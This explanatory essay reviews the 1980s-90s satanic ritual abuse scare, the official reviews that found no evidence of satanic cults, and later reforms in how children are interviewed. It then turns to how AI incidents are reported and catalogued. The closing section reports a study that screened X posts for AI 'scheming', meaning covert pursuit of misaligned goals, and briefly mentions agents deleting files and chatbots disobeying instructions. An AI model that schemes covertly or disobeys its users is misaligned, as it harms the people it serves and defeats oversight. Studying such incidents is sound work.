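Legislators are still interested in the subject. The Wild Hunt's *Utah introduces bill echoing 1980s Satanic Panic* reported that Representative Ken Ivory had proposed a crime of ritual child abuse, with a county sheriff's support. Ivory returned with the Utah Legislature's *Ritual Abuse Amendments* (2025), which the governor signed in March 2025, according to the Utah PTA's *Ritual Abuse Amendments* (2025). The law is more cautious than Idaho's because a ritual counts only towards the sentence of someone already convicted of an offence against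 a child. But its definition of "ritual" is broad enough to cover a baptism or a student initiation. It also requires police training to cover sexual assault during rituals.

### Legal changes with other causes

Other reforms of the period addressed real problems in prosecuting child abuse. Most abusers act without witnesses, so requiring corroboration of a child's word lets many of them go free. Campaigners persuaded states to drop such rules during the 1970s, before the ritual cases began. The change also allowed juries to convict on children's testimony alone even when bad interviews had shaped it, a risk that few people foresaw.

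Frightened children also struggled to testify in front of the person they were accusing. In *Maryland v. Craig* (1990), the case of a woman who ran a nursery school, the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a child could testify from another room by closed-circuit television. The trial judge first had to find that facing the defendant would distress that particular child too much to communicate reasonably. Defence lawyers could still cross-examine the child while the jury watched, but the procedure could not undo months of suggestive questions before the trial. The ruling did not depend on satanic claims, though Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent cited the Jordan investigation as a warning of the harm children's mistaken testimony could do.

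Longer time limits for lawsuits had a more mixed origin. Many people abused as children cannot face suing, or do not understand the harm, until the ordinary deadline has passed. In 1986, the Supreme Court of Washington State refused to extend the deadline for a woman who said she had recovered her memories in therapy, partly because there was no objective evidence to check them against. The state's legislature soon changed the law to allow such claims, and many other states followed. The reform did not rest on ritual claims, since the woman had accused her father rather than a cult, but it relied partly on the theory behind *Michelle Remembers*, that therapy can reliably uncover abuse a patient has forgotten.

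### Two explanations of the spread

In a 1972 book, Cohen based his theory of moral panic on the British reaction to seaside fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later proposed five signs of such a panic: widespread concern, hostility towards the people blamed, broad agreement that the threat is real, disproportion, and a tendency to flare up and fade quickly. The satanic abuse scare had all of them to some degree. Goode and Ben-Yehuda also distinguished panics that start with the general public from those driven by elites or interest groups. Events in Idaho look like a mixture of the two, because police trainers, therapists and churches organised a fear that many parents already had.

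This theory explains well why the alarm focused on devil-worshippers. Hodges traces the image of the satanic child-killer to the European witch trials, and that image gave people a ready-made villain. The theory explains less well why an ordinarily sceptical detective would believe a photocopied handout.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe a more detailed mechanism in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Suppose Ames says he believes a claim, and Barr, who had doubts, accepts it because Ames does. Cotton sees two believers and joins them, so Douglas sees three, though perhaps none of them has examined any evidence. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade. In a reputational cascade, people keep quiet or pretend to agree because dissent would damage their reputations. The two usually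 reinforce each other, and "availability entrepreneurs" may start them deliberately by publicising striking cases. A claim can also seem truer merely because one person repeats it, as could happen when the same lecturers kept appearing, or when users repost one AI incident report many times.

Kuran and Sunstein's main examples are scares about pollution and food, but the mechanism they describe fits the seminars well. Most officers knew nothing about cults and had to rely on what others told them. Doubters also risked their reputations. Lanning was accused of being a satanist who had infiltrated the FBI, and many child-protection workers treated any challenge to children's accounts as a denial that abuse existed. Kuran and Sunstein would expect a belief with so little evidence to be fragile, and public belief did weaken within about a decade.

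A cascade can also spread a true belief. Kuran and Sunstein say that these campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy. The women's movement of the 1970s may be an example, because it made Americans recognise how often relatives abuse children. Showing that people copied a belief from one another therefore does not prove it false.

Critics have long complained that people can use "panic" to label any concern they do not share. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) similarly object in *Fear of Democracy* that Sunstein's work on risk overlooks the contested cultural values at stake in regulation. Oake warns that alarm about conspiracy theorists can turn them into folk devils as well. These objections are fair when the only evidence of panic is that people are upset, but weaker when someone can compare the alarm with a count, as with the 50,000 alleged abductions that turned out to be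 a few hundred. "Panic" is a reasonable word for the belief in murderous cults, but a poor one for the wider concern about child abuse, a common crime that Americans had ignored for decades.

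## What did official reviews find when they looked for corroboration?

Between 1992 and 1995, four reviews in the United States and Britain looked for corroboration of ritual abuse allegations. None found an organised satanic group that had abused or killed children. Three found a few people who had abused children while claiming magical powers or using religious or satanic trappings.

### Why Kenneth Lanning changed his mind

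The FBI's *Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse* (1992) grew out of the advice Lanning's unit gave police forces on unusual crimes, not a formal inquiry. Early in 1983, officers began asking him about a new kind of case, involving several very young victims, several offenders who controlled them through fear, and bizarre or ceremonial acts. He tended to believe the allegations at first, because years of studying deviant behaviour had led him to think it quite possible that a few secretive people were killing victims in rituals and getting away with it.

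But the number of cases kept growing, until hundreds of people were accusing thousands of offenders of abusing or murdering tens of thousands of victims, with little or no corroboration. Lanning came to see the matching stories, believers' main evidence, as the biggest reason for doubt, because each new story made the supposed conspiracy larger and harder to hide. The United States had about 23,000 murders a year. If the claims of mass sacrifice were true, satanists were killing more than twice as many people as all other murderers combined.

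Murder on that scale should leave physical traces. A killer may hide a body, but Lanning thought it much harder to remove every sign of a killing that involved sex, blood and mutilation. Police had dug extensively where witnesses said the bodies lay, but had found none in the cases he knew of. They had also seized large amounts of child pornography, but none of it showed the ceremonies that victims said the cults had filmed. Believers replied that the cults burned bodies in portable ovens, hid them beneath other people's coffins or ate them. Any of these explanations might be true of one murder, but for the believers to be right, something similar had to be true of every murder.

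Conspirators also quarrel, envy one another's share, and inform on their partners when they get into trouble. Lanning's closest American comparison was the Ku Klux Klan, which informants infiltrated and members betrayed. He also cited the gang that killed Mark Kilroy in Mexico to show how such groups make mistakes and leave evidence. He accepted that two or three people might commit a ritual murder and escape detection, so his argument applies only to large conspiracies. It has little bearing on ordinary sexual abuse, which often only the abuser and the child know about.

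Lanning conceded that nobody could prove the cults did not exist. He therefore put the burden of proof on the people who said they did, as a criminal court would. He wrote that police should not accept a duty to prove that a crime never happened. By 1992 American police had been investigating these claims for at least eight years, so the lack of evidence meant much more than it would have if nobody had looked.

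Lanning did not conclude that the witnesses had invented everything. A single detail, true or false, does not settle whether a whole story is true. One child reported walking through a wall, which sounds impossible, but the wall was unfinished and the child had walked between the studs. Lanning thought that trauma, childhood fears, deliberate trickery by an abuser, mental illness, pressure from adults and urban legends could each distort an account, and that most cases involved some mixture of these. One mother had thought that either her son was a pathological liar or satanists controlled her town, and she told Lanning she felt better after hearing his explanation.

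Lanning believed that most people who alleged ritual abuse had suffered some kind of abuse or trauma. He gave no figures, and he published no list of his cases for other researchers to check. His cases were also the ones that police found difficult enough to bring to the FBI.

### Counting the cases

*Characteristics and Sources of Allegations of Ritualistic Child Abuse* (Goodman, Qin and colleagues, 1994) reported the first national survey, which was federally funded. The researchers wrote to 19,272 psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers, and about 36% sent a usable reply. They asked whether each clinician had met any cases of ritual abuse, or of abuse connected with religion more generally, such as beating a child to drive out the devil. Clinicians who had met a case received a longer questionnaire about the evidence. Prosecutors, social service departments and police forces received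 similar questions. The researchers had details of about 2,300 cases, of which roughly 1,500 involved ritual allegations, although the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds No Proof of Child Abuse by Satanists* described a study of 12,000 accusations.

A very small group of clinicians, each claiming to have treated scores of cases, made most of the reports. Only 13% of those who replied had met an adult who described ritual abuse in childhood, and 11% had met a child who described it. Colleagues may have referred such patients to some of the group as specialists, but the pattern also fits therapists who had learned at conferences what to look for.

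A third of the adult ritual cases included allegations of cannibalism, but the evidence was usually only the patient's words or behaviour. One clinician cited "only patient's disclosure via hypnotherapy". When clinicians mentioned physical evidence, it was usually scars, and nobody had established whether the patients had caused the scars themselves. In one case, three adult siblings described burn marks on their genitals, but a medical examination found no scars.

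Goodman and colleagues found no hard evidence of cults that passed abuse down the generations, but they found a few real cases on a much smaller scale. In one, a court convicted a man and a woman of sexually abusing two victims, whom they had taken into a desert and frightened with animal bones.

The religious cases show that the questionnaire could detect real abuse, which makes the lack of evidence for cults more significant. Parents had admitted to violent exorcisms, and one father had killed his children during one. Where parents had withheld medical care for religious reasons, medical evidence or a confession supported every case that involved a child patient. Allegations against clergy had much less hard evidence, although later inquiries in several countries established that such abuse was widespread. The survey is therefore weak evidence against secret sexual abuse by individuals,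 but much stronger evidence against allegations of repeated murder.

Lack of evidence made little difference to what clinicians believed. Nearly all accepted their patients' accounts, including the ritual parts. In a closer analysis of 490 cases, their belief in the ritual or religious parts varied with the number of bizarre features in the story, but not with the evidence for those parts.

However, in the cases that public agencies reported, the conviction rate for ritual allegations was almost as high as for religious ones, which surprised the researchers. A conviction might mean that abuse had happened without any cult, or that a jury had made the same kind of mistake as juries in Kern County. The survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because the researchers relied on respondents' accounts of the evidence and did not examine it themselves. Only about a fifth of the agencies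 replied to the first letter, and only a quarter of those that had encountered a case completed the long questionnaire.

The same team asked children aged 3 to 16 what they knew about the devil, and showed them pictures and symbols. Many knew that the devil was supposed to kill people, and some of the older children mentioned animal sacrifice or drinking blood. None described satanic sexual abuse. The researchers could not ask about it directly, for ethical reasons, but the result suggests that children were unlikely to invent the full story without help. That fits what psychologists had found about suggestive interviews, in which an adult's questions could supply the parts they didn't know.

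### The British study

Britain's Department of Health ordered its own study after social workers took children from their homes on the Orkney island of South Ronaldsay in 1991. Some people asked why the job had gone to an anthropologist. According to Hansard (1994), the official record of Parliament, a minister answered that independent reviewers had chosen the application on scientific merit without knowing who wrote it.

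*Extent and Nature of Organised and Ritual Abuse* (La Fontaine, 1994) drew on a survey of police and social services in England and Wales and on the files of children under court protection. It estimated that the authorities dealt with 242 cases of organised abuse a year, about 21 of which included ritual or satanic allegations. *Satanic abuse dismissed as 'myth' by government inquiry* (Waterhouse, 1994) reported that La Fontaine studied 84 cases with such allegations and found no evidence of satanic rites in any of them.

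In three of the 84 cases, La Fontaine found good evidence that abusers had claimed mystical powers to entrap children and keep them compliant. She called these cases "ritual, not satanic", because the abusers' main aim was sexual and the ritual was a means to it. A looser definition of ritual abuse could include all three, but none resembled the stories of child sacrifice and cannibalism that had alarmed the public.

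She also found that social workers had often interviewed children badly, with leading questions, too many sessions and inducements to agree. The health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, said the study had "exposed the myth of satanic abuse". David Blunkett, Labour's health spokesman, pointed out that many of the children had nevertheless been sexually abused. Another Labour MP, Llin Golding, wanted a second investigation and objected that one person's failure to find evidence did not disprove the existence of satanic abuse. Golding was right about the logic, as Lanning had been, but her objection is weaker because La Fontaine had looked at more than a handful of cases.

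### Checking the stories in Utah

Surveys and files could not show whether visits to the places witnesses described would support their accounts. In Utah, where a newspaper poll found that 90% of residents believed ritual abuse of children was occurring, the state provided $250,000 to investigate. Two experienced investigators spent about two years on the work. *Ritual Crime in the State of Utah* (King and Jacobson, 1995) describes more than 125 cases, over 40 of which included allegations of murder.

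Many of the claims were specific enough to check. An eleven-year-old girl said cult members had abused her in two mortuaries. An investigator asked her to draw floor plans, visited both buildings and concluded she had never been inside either. A woman gave the time and place of a sacrifice due the next day, so police and wildlife officers kept watch, but nobody came. The same thing happened every time a witness named a specific meeting. Other witnesses led investigators to the sites of sacrifices they said had happened only hours or nights earlier, but the investigators found no sign of a crime. These failures are more informative than a failed search for a thirty-year-old grave, because too little time had passed for the evidence to disappear.

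Some allegations turned out to be at least partly true. Three adult sisters separately described robes, candles, animal sacrifice and severe sexual abuse in their childhood. When King and Jacobson questioned the parents, both admitted serious sexual and physical crimes against their daughters and named other participants. The state could not prosecute because the crimes were more than 25 years old and past the legal deadline. In Ogden, a self-proclaimed prophet named Arvin Shreeve led a group of about 100 people, the Zion Society, and taught that its children should take part in sex. Courts convicted Shreeve and eleven others. The case shows that an organised group can abuse children for several years before anyone stops it. However, the group was not satanic, and the case fits Lanning's argument quite well, since the group was eventually discovered and left enough evidence for twelve convictions.

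The two men found no physical evidence of organised satanic cults, but their conclusion was more tentative than La Fontaine's. They wrote that a lack of prosecutions did not make the reports fictitious, and that the proverb about smoke and fire was perhaps the best advice. They also recommended that the state keep specialist investigators for these cases. The proverb seems to fit their own results poorly, because the reports they followed up had mostly led to nothing. Many police chiefs were no more sceptical, and 69 of the 91 departments that answered a questionnaire thought ritual crimes were taking place without police knowledge. Mike King was more definite years later. He said in KSL Podcasts' *Bonus 1* that only about three or four cases had produced confessions that an abuser had used satanic beliefs to control victims.

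Neighbouring Idaho reached a similar result in the case that had prompted its ritual-abuse law. According to FAIR's *Ritual child abuse accusations in the 1990s*, a page from a group that defends the Latter-day Saint church, the state's attorney general concluded that animals had mutilated the baby found near Rupert and that the boy who described satanic killings had not witnessed any.

### The McMartin tunnels

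Several McMartin pupils said their teachers had taken them through tunnels under the school. Unlike most of what the children described, a tunnel should still be there years later. In March 1985 parents began digging on the lot next to the school, and the district attorney's office then hired an archaeology firm, which found no tunnels. The result is more credible because finding tunnels would have helped the prosecution.

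Parents organised a second dig in 1990, after the first trial, and hired the archaeologist E. Gary Stickel to lead it. Stickel reported areas of disturbed soil beneath the building and concluded that they were filled-in tunnels. The dig also turned up a plastic sandwich bag from the early 1980s, which believers still cite as proof that somebody had been digging while the school was open.

The psychologist W. Joseph Wyatt reviewed the dig in 2002 and argued that Stickel had found old rubbish pits. Nearly everything in the soil, including bottles, tin cans and other household waste, dated from before the school was built in 1966. Wyatt suggested that rodents had carried in the few small objects that were more recent. His explanation seems considerably more likely, because staff filling in tunnels in the 1980s would have needed a large supply of rubbish that was already decades old. The sandwich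 bag hasn't been fully explained, but one light object is weak evidence of a tunnel. Even a real tunnel would not have shown that anyone abused a child in it.

### Was everything false?

None of the four reviews tried to decide whether the defendants in the famous nursery cases were guilty. Many people later assumed they were all innocent, an assumption the political scientist Ross Cheit challenged in *The Witch-Hunt Narrative* (2014), which drew on fifteen years of research into the original trials. He argues that journalists and academics turned McMartin and dozens of other cases into a simple story of hysteria, and often ignored significant evidence of abuse. In *A Response to Articles and Commentaries on The Witch-Hunt Narrative*, Cheit adds that the McMartin case began with credible evidence of child sexual abuse, and that his critics have used "mythical numbers" to exaggerate how many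 people were wrongly convicted.

The fiercest replies to Cheit's book came from the National Center for Reason and Justice, which supports people it believes were wrongly convicted. Its *The Witch Hunt Narrative* accuses Cheit of countless errors and omissions, of denying well-documented events, and of prosecuting innocent people a second time through innuendo. Some academic reviewers were much more favorable. Whittier (2016), in *The Witch-Hunt Narrative*, called the book the definitive work on the nursery cases. A review in a journal of psychiatry and law, also titled *The Witch-Hunt Narrative*, found the book's argument compelling. That review cites a finding by David Finkelhor and colleagues that authorities substantiated only 21% of allegations of day care sexual abuse between 1983 and 1985. If that is right, officials rejected most such allegations even at the height of the alarm, though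 they accepted a substantial minority.

Cheit is probably right that the story of pure hysteria is too simple. In the Jordan case, for example, James Rud really had abused children. But a case can begin with a real crime and then go wrong, so credible early evidence in McMartin would not make the later accusations against other teachers any more reliable. Cheit's argument is much weaker as an account of the whole period. Most of the Kern County exonerations followed retractions by the witnesses themselves, which cannot be explained by later writers oversimplifying the story. Even a successful defence of particular prosecutions would not supply the missing evidence for satanic cults.

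Some child-protection specialists, including Hanson and Brown (2026) in *Shining a light on Organised Ritual Abuse*, still argue that organised ritual abuse is real and that professionals wrongly dismiss it. Their opening example is a three-year-old boy from the Broxtowe estate in Nottinghamshire who told foster carers in 1986 that his relatives had abused him. Courts later convicted members of the family of serious sexual offences. A team of police and social workers then examined the allegations of satanic abuse and rejected them. Broxtowe is therefore good evidence that family members can abuse children together on a large scale, but poor evidence of organised abuse by satanists.

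### The two costs

Lanning thought that careless belief in ritual abuse harmed people on both sides of a case, including innocent people who came under suspicion. In 1990, police and social workers in the English town of Rochdale took 19 children from three families because they suspected satanic abuse, and the families later sued. In Utah, King and Jacobson warned that an allegation alone could ruin someone's standing in a community. Some officers who closed a case for lack of evidence were accused of secretly belonging to the alleged cult.

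Lanning was angrier about the second harm. He was "outraged" that some people were getting away with molesting children because investigators could not prove they were also devil-worshippers who practised human sacrifice and cannibalism. Once a case included those claims, a defence lawyer could use the least believable part of a child's account to discredit the rest. Goodman and colleagues also worried that courts and scientists who had learned to doubt satanic stories would start to doubt real victims.

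He recommended investigating the crime and leaving the religion out of it. He wrote that mental health professionals could not reliably tell which parts of an account were accurate, so prosecutors should ask a jury to believe only what the investigation could corroborate, which might still amount to a serious crime. For example, a prosecutor would charge a man with an assault supported by medical evidence without also asking the jury to believe the claims about robes and murdered babies.

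## What changed in child-abuse investigation afterwards?

Lanning's *Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse* also explains how to check a statement for contamination by tracing where it came from. An officer should establish the order of disclosures, including what the child said first, to whom, and how long it took to reach the police, and then list every earlier interview and its purpose. Lanning expected longer delays and more interviews to cause more trouble. He did not accept second-hand versions of what a child had said, so officers had to verify each statement themselves.

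Investigators also had to look for every way the witness could have learned the details. That might mean visiting the child's home and the alleged scene, watching television programmes the child had seen, and checking the background of everyone who had asked about the abuse. Lanning thought this work could help convict the guilty. Matching statements become much stronger evidence if police can rule out contamination. Police who find a source of contamination may be able to explain an unbelievable detail and still prosecute the rest of the case.

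Police could have separate teams interview different children, to avoid adding contamination of their own. The teams would share information only through a supervisor, who would decide what each needed to know. Parents were harder to manage. Lanning advised updating them regularly, because parents who lost faith in the police tended to question their own children and compare results with other families. He admitted that nobody can undo contamination, and he had little advice for a case that was already out of control.

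In Lanning's view, how much corroboration someone needs depends on what they are about to do. A parent can act on a child's word alone, but a social worker needs more before taking a child into care, and a police officer needs still more before making an arrest. Lanning applied the same rule to therapists who lectured or spoke to the media, since what they said there could affect many more people than what they said to one patient.

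### Cleveland, Orkney and recorded interviews

Britain's first large inquiry concerned a case in Cleveland, in north-east England, that had no satanic element. In 1987 two paediatricians there diagnosed sexual abuse in 121 children within a few months, often relying on a disputed physical sign. Social workers removed many of the children from their homes, and most later returned. In her 1988 report, the judge Elizabeth Butler-Sloss advised interviewers to keep an open mind, ask open-ended questions and hold no more than two interviews if possible. She also discouraged the term "disclosure interview", because it implies that the child has abuse to disclose.

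Social workers in Orkney made some of the same mistakes less than three years later. On 27 February 1991 they took nine children, aged eight to fifteen, from four families on South Ronaldsay, after children already in care had described sexual rituals in a quarry. According to The Therapeutic Care Journal's *The Orkney Inquiry*, the nine children went home on 4 April, when a local court ruled the proceedings incompetent. A higher court overturned that ruling in June, but the University of Edinburgh's *Orkney child abuse case & inquiry* explains that the official in charge abandoned the case because publicity had compromised it. No court tested the allegations, and prosecutors brought no charges.

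The government asked another judge, Lord Clyde, to examine how the authorities had behaved, but not whether the abuse had happened. According to The Independent, he found the records of the crucial early interviews inadequate and thought interviewers had asked leading questions and been "unduly concerned with their own agenda". He wanted a full written record as soon as possible after every interview. He also said that social workers should take a child's claim seriously without necessarily accepting it as true. Clyde attributed most of the failures to honest mistakes, and the British Association of Social Workers' *Orkney 30 years on* still draws the lesson that good faith is not enough.

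In 1992, the Home Office and the Department of Health issued a *Memorandum of Good Practice* for England and Wales. It advised police and social workers to build rapport, let the child give an account in their own words, and only then ask narrower questions. A recent change in the law allowed courts there to accept a video recording of an early interview as a child's main evidence. Juries could now see how an interviewer had obtained an allegation, and children no longer had to repeat the whole story in court months later, although the defence could still cross-examine them.

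Written advice changed interviews less than its writers had hoped. *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2007) reviewed studies from six countries, including Britain, in which interviewers rarely asked open questions. Even interviewers with extensive training rarely asked them, and often believed they were following the recommendations.

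### The NICHD protocol

Lamb and other researchers at the US government's National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) responded in the 1990s by writing an interview guide that gives the wording of many questions. Police and social workers in several countries now use this guide, the NICHD protocol, or something close to it.

The interviewer starts with ground rules, telling the child that the interviewer was not there and does not know what happened, that the child may say "I don't know", and that the child should correct the interviewer's mistakes. ISPCAN (2021), an international society against child abuse, publishes a version in which the interviewer calls an older child a two-year-old and waits for a correction. A child who has corrected this mistake may find it easier to reject a false suggestion later.

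Next the interviewer asks the child to describe a recent, neutral event in detail. This practice narrative gets the child used to giving long answers from memory and shows them how much detail the interviewer wants.

The interview is riskiest when it turns to the suspected abuse, because the interviewer should not be the first to mention it. The interviewer usually starts by asking whether the child knows why they are talking today. If that produces nothing, and there is good reason to suspect abuse, the interviewer gradually narrows the prompts. In one late prompt, the interviewer mentions that a teacher has reported something the child said about touching, but leaves out who did it and where. La Rooy, Brubacher and colleagues acknowledge in *The NICHD protocol* that this prompt is suggestive and would use it only if necessary. They cite a finding that more than four-fifths of the children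 who made allegations did so in answer to a completely open prompt.

After a child makes an allegation, the interviewer invites a full account, asks whether the alleged event happened once or more than once, and then works through the types of question below. In this example, the child has already said that a man hit him in a car.

| Type of question | Example | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | "Tell me everything that happened." | First |
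| Cued invitation | "You mentioned a car. Tell me about the car." | To draw out more of the child's own account |
| Directive question | "What colour was the car?" | After open invitations have run out |
| Option-posing question | "Did it hurt?" | Late, and only if a crucial detail is missing |
| Suggestive question | "It hurt a lot, didn't it?" | Avoid |

The order matters because an option-posing question introduces something the child has not mentioned, which may then appear in later answers. An interviewer who has to ask one should follow it with an open question. Directive questions are safer but can still cause confusion. La Rooy and colleagues mention an interviewee who, when asked the colour of a car, gave the colour of its interior.

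### Does the protocol work?

Field studies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Israel found that interviewers who used the protocol asked at least three times as many open questions, and about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones. Children as young as four gave nearly half of their information in response to open invitations, but about a quarter of the details in protocol interviews still came from those riskier questions. The evidence on preschool children is less settled. *Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations* notes that some studies found preschoolers needed extra help to stay on the subject and recall specific details.

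Researchers seldom know what really happened to a child in a police case, so most of these studies measured what interviewers asked and how much detail children gave, not how many errors the children made. The argument that the protocol makes children's accounts more accurate rests mainly on laboratory experiments, in which answers to open questions are more likely to be right. The few field studies that were able to assess accuracy agree with the experiments. The inference seems sound, though much of the research comes from people who helped design the protocol.

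A larger American study, *Do Best Practice Interviews with Child Abuse Victims Influence Case Processing?* (Pipe, Orbach and colleagues, 2008), compared 551 cases from before a group of detectives learned the protocol with 729 from after. Prosecutors filed charges in 45.0% of the earlier cases and 54.4% of the later ones. Only 30 cases went to trial, with convictions in 7 of the 13 earlier trials and 16 of the 17 later ones. The same detectives handled both sets of cases, which makes the comparison fairer, but something else could have changed over the six years. The figures also do not show that the later allegations were more often true, because a clear, detailed account can persuade a prosecutor whether or not it is accurate.

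Training mattered as much as the protocol. In *The Effects of Intensive Training and Ongoing Supervision*, Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues trained 21 experienced interviewers in four ways, and compared 96 of their later interviews with 96 similar ones from before the training. Interviewers who attended an intensive course but had no continuing training improved little. Interviewers clearly improved only when they both used the full protocol and attended regular workshops to review recent interviews. In a related study, interviewers asked fewer open questions within six months of losing their supervision. The protocol also cannot correct for what happened before the interview, such as the questioning at home in the McMartin case.

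### Does careful questioning miss real abuse?

Some interviewers in the 1980s had argued that frightened children need to be pressed to talk, and the protocol's designers partly agreed. More than a third of suspected victims do not report abuse in a formal interview, and some stay silent even when there is clear evidence of abuse. Lamb and colleagues acknowledged in 2007 that their method helped children remember but did little for those who were afraid or ashamed to speak.

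In response, they revised the protocol to include more emotional support. Interviewers learned to notice and respond to reluctance, for example by using the child's name, acknowledging feelings and thanking the child for their effort. Unlike the Wee Care interviewers, they were not to praise particular answers. *Timely disclosures mean timely interventions for young offenders and victims* (Lamb, 2019) reports that the more supportive interviewers did not ask leading questions more often.

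Israel made the revised version compulsory in April 2015, which allowed researchers to compare 14,874 children interviewed before and after the change. Most were suspected victims of physical abuse. The share who made an allegation rose slightly, from 70.6% to 73.2%, but nobody knows how many of the additional allegations were true. A separate study of 426 children is more informative because independent evidence showed that all of them had been abused. Those who had the revised interview were more likely to say so. But because the study included only abused children, it could not test whether the extra support also produces false allegations.

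The objection is therefore right that neutral questions alone will miss some victims, but this does not justify the old methods, since interviewers can be kinder without suggesting an answer. In the American charging study, prosecutors brought more cases after detectives adopted the protocol, which gives little reason to think that stricter interviewing lets more offenders go free.

### Taint hearings

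Better interviews came too late for children whom investigators had already questioned badly. In *State v. Michaels* (1994), the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled that a judge should hold what lawyers call a taint hearing to examine the questioning before any jury heard the children.

The defendant must first produce "some evidence" that suggestive or coercive questioning led to a child's statements. The judges put this burden on the defence because they did not want courts to treat children as less reliable than other witnesses. If the defendant succeeds, the state must prove that the child's account is still reliable enough to use. It must do so by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". The state can point to independent evidence or call experts to argue that the questioning did not affect that particular child. Experts for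 either side may discuss the interview methods, but not whether the child is believable. If the judge admits the testimony, the jury decides how much weight to give it, without regard to the judge's ruling.

Michaels easily met the first test, and the judges called the challenge facing the state "formidable". Prosecutors dropped the case that December, so she never had the type of hearing that the ruling in her case introduced.

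Courts rarely screened a witness's testimony in this way, but New Jersey courts already did so for witnesses who had identified a suspect in a suggestive line-up or recalled a crime under hypnosis. In all three situations, a mistaken witness may be sincere and completely certain, so cross-examination might not expose the mistake. Opponents replied that the rule created a new obstacle for children, and that courts already held hearings on whether a young child was competent to testify.

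Courts in other states disagreed over that argument. Washington's supreme court declined in 1998 to require a separate hearing, since the defence could raise the problem when the judge considered competence. Pennsylvania's supreme court allowed the same approach in 2003 but, unlike New Jersey's, left the burden of proof on the defendant. A New York decision published by FindLaw noted that no appeal court in the state had required taint hearings, and that some trial judges had granted them while others had refused. Shanks (2010) objects that ordinary competency hearings make little or no attempt to find out whether a child can reliably describe a series of events. That seems a serious weakness in relying on them, because a child with a false memory may still understand what it means to tell the truth.

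### Where the reforms took hold

Israel has gone furthest. It has had a compulsory national protocol since the late 1990s, and interviewers regularly meet to review one another's work. Before 2003, Finland had no rules for these interviews, and psychiatric staff often questioned children repeatedly without recording it. In the Netherlands, *Beliefs About Children's Memory and Child Investigative Interviewing Practices* found that staff at Safe Home, the agency that first receives reports of abuse, did not use a tested interview method. They also used aids such as drawings of the human figure, which can increase the risk of false memories. Lamb wrote in 2019 that nobody had been able to assess how widely British police and social workers follow the principles that nearly all experts endorse.

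Defence lawyers can also use a detailed procedure against interviewers in court. In Salt Lake City, they attacked interviewers for not asking every question in the protocol, so officials there renamed it "guidelines".

Lanning, Clyde, the New Jersey judges and the protocol's designers worked on different parts of the problem, but they all gave special weight to the child's first account. They wanted investigators to preserve it as the child gave it, record the questions that led to it, and keep other explanations open until the evidence ruled them out. An investigator can do this without doubting the child. Lanning told officers that their duty was to listen to victims and find the facts, and that they had no duty to believe what victims said.

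## Where do AI incident reports come from, and who checks them?

The first account of an AI incident is often a social media post, which nobody has to check before it appears. A user whose coding agent has deleted a folder can post a screenshot and an angry comment within minutes. Other users may question the story, but most can see only what the first user chose to show.

News editors are supposed to check more. A careful reporter contacts the user, asks the developer for its account and looks for records, but a busy one may rewrite another outlet's story, and readers often cannot tell which was done. Developers hold the best records and have published some of the most detailed incident reports, though they are investigating their own products and choose what to release. Some laws also require companies to report serious incidents to regulators.

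### Two public databases

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue whose human editors decide what goes in. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes how the editing works. By early 2025 the catalogue held more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 outside reports. Its working definition of an incident is an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. An entry therefore records a public allegation, which the editors have not necessarily verified. "Near harm" covers cases such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. A separate category, "issues", is for harm that has yet to happen or be detected.

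The editors rely mainly on news stories, legal allegations and other public disclosures. They often cannot find out how the AI system worked, how many people it harmed, or whether the harm would have happened without it. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that their basic editing method does not explicitly deal with this uncertainty. Annotators can record it with an optional classification scheme, by marking each suspected technical cause as "known" or "potential" and keeping the passage that supports the label. But they had applied the scheme to only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the total.

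Incidents are also difficult to count. Dutch officials, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud. Editors could record this as one incident or as one for each family. A rise in entries may therefore reflect editors' decisions and reporters' interest as much as any change in the amount of harm.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that relies more on software. The monitor groups news articles about the same event into one entry. In entries such as *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, AI writes the summary and the reasons for the classification. An event is labelled an "incident" if harm has occurred and a "hazard" if harm could plausibly follow.

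Both databases reflect what the press chooses to cover. Reporters prefer stories that are new, emotional or fatal, so a technical failure at a small company may never reach either database. Articles that all repeat one press release can also look like several sources. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, add that entries can take days, weeks or months to appear, which is too slow for an emergency. They tried to avoid these problems by working directly from users' posts.

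### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded their project. They were looking for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and narrowed them down in four stages.

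| Stage | Method | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Search for posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| First screening | A cheap language model removed unrelated posts, with instructions to keep doubtful ones | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each post from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept scores of 5 or more | 895 posts |
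| Removing duplicates | Software grouped posts that seemed to describe the same event | 698 incidents |

The paper's summary calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", but a post could be included with any image, so some probably contained no transcript. Fewer than one in 200 of the posts later scored 5 or more.

A score of 5 meant that a transcript or screenshot gave clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, and that an ordinary mistake was a less likely explanation. It also meant that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there were doubts about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

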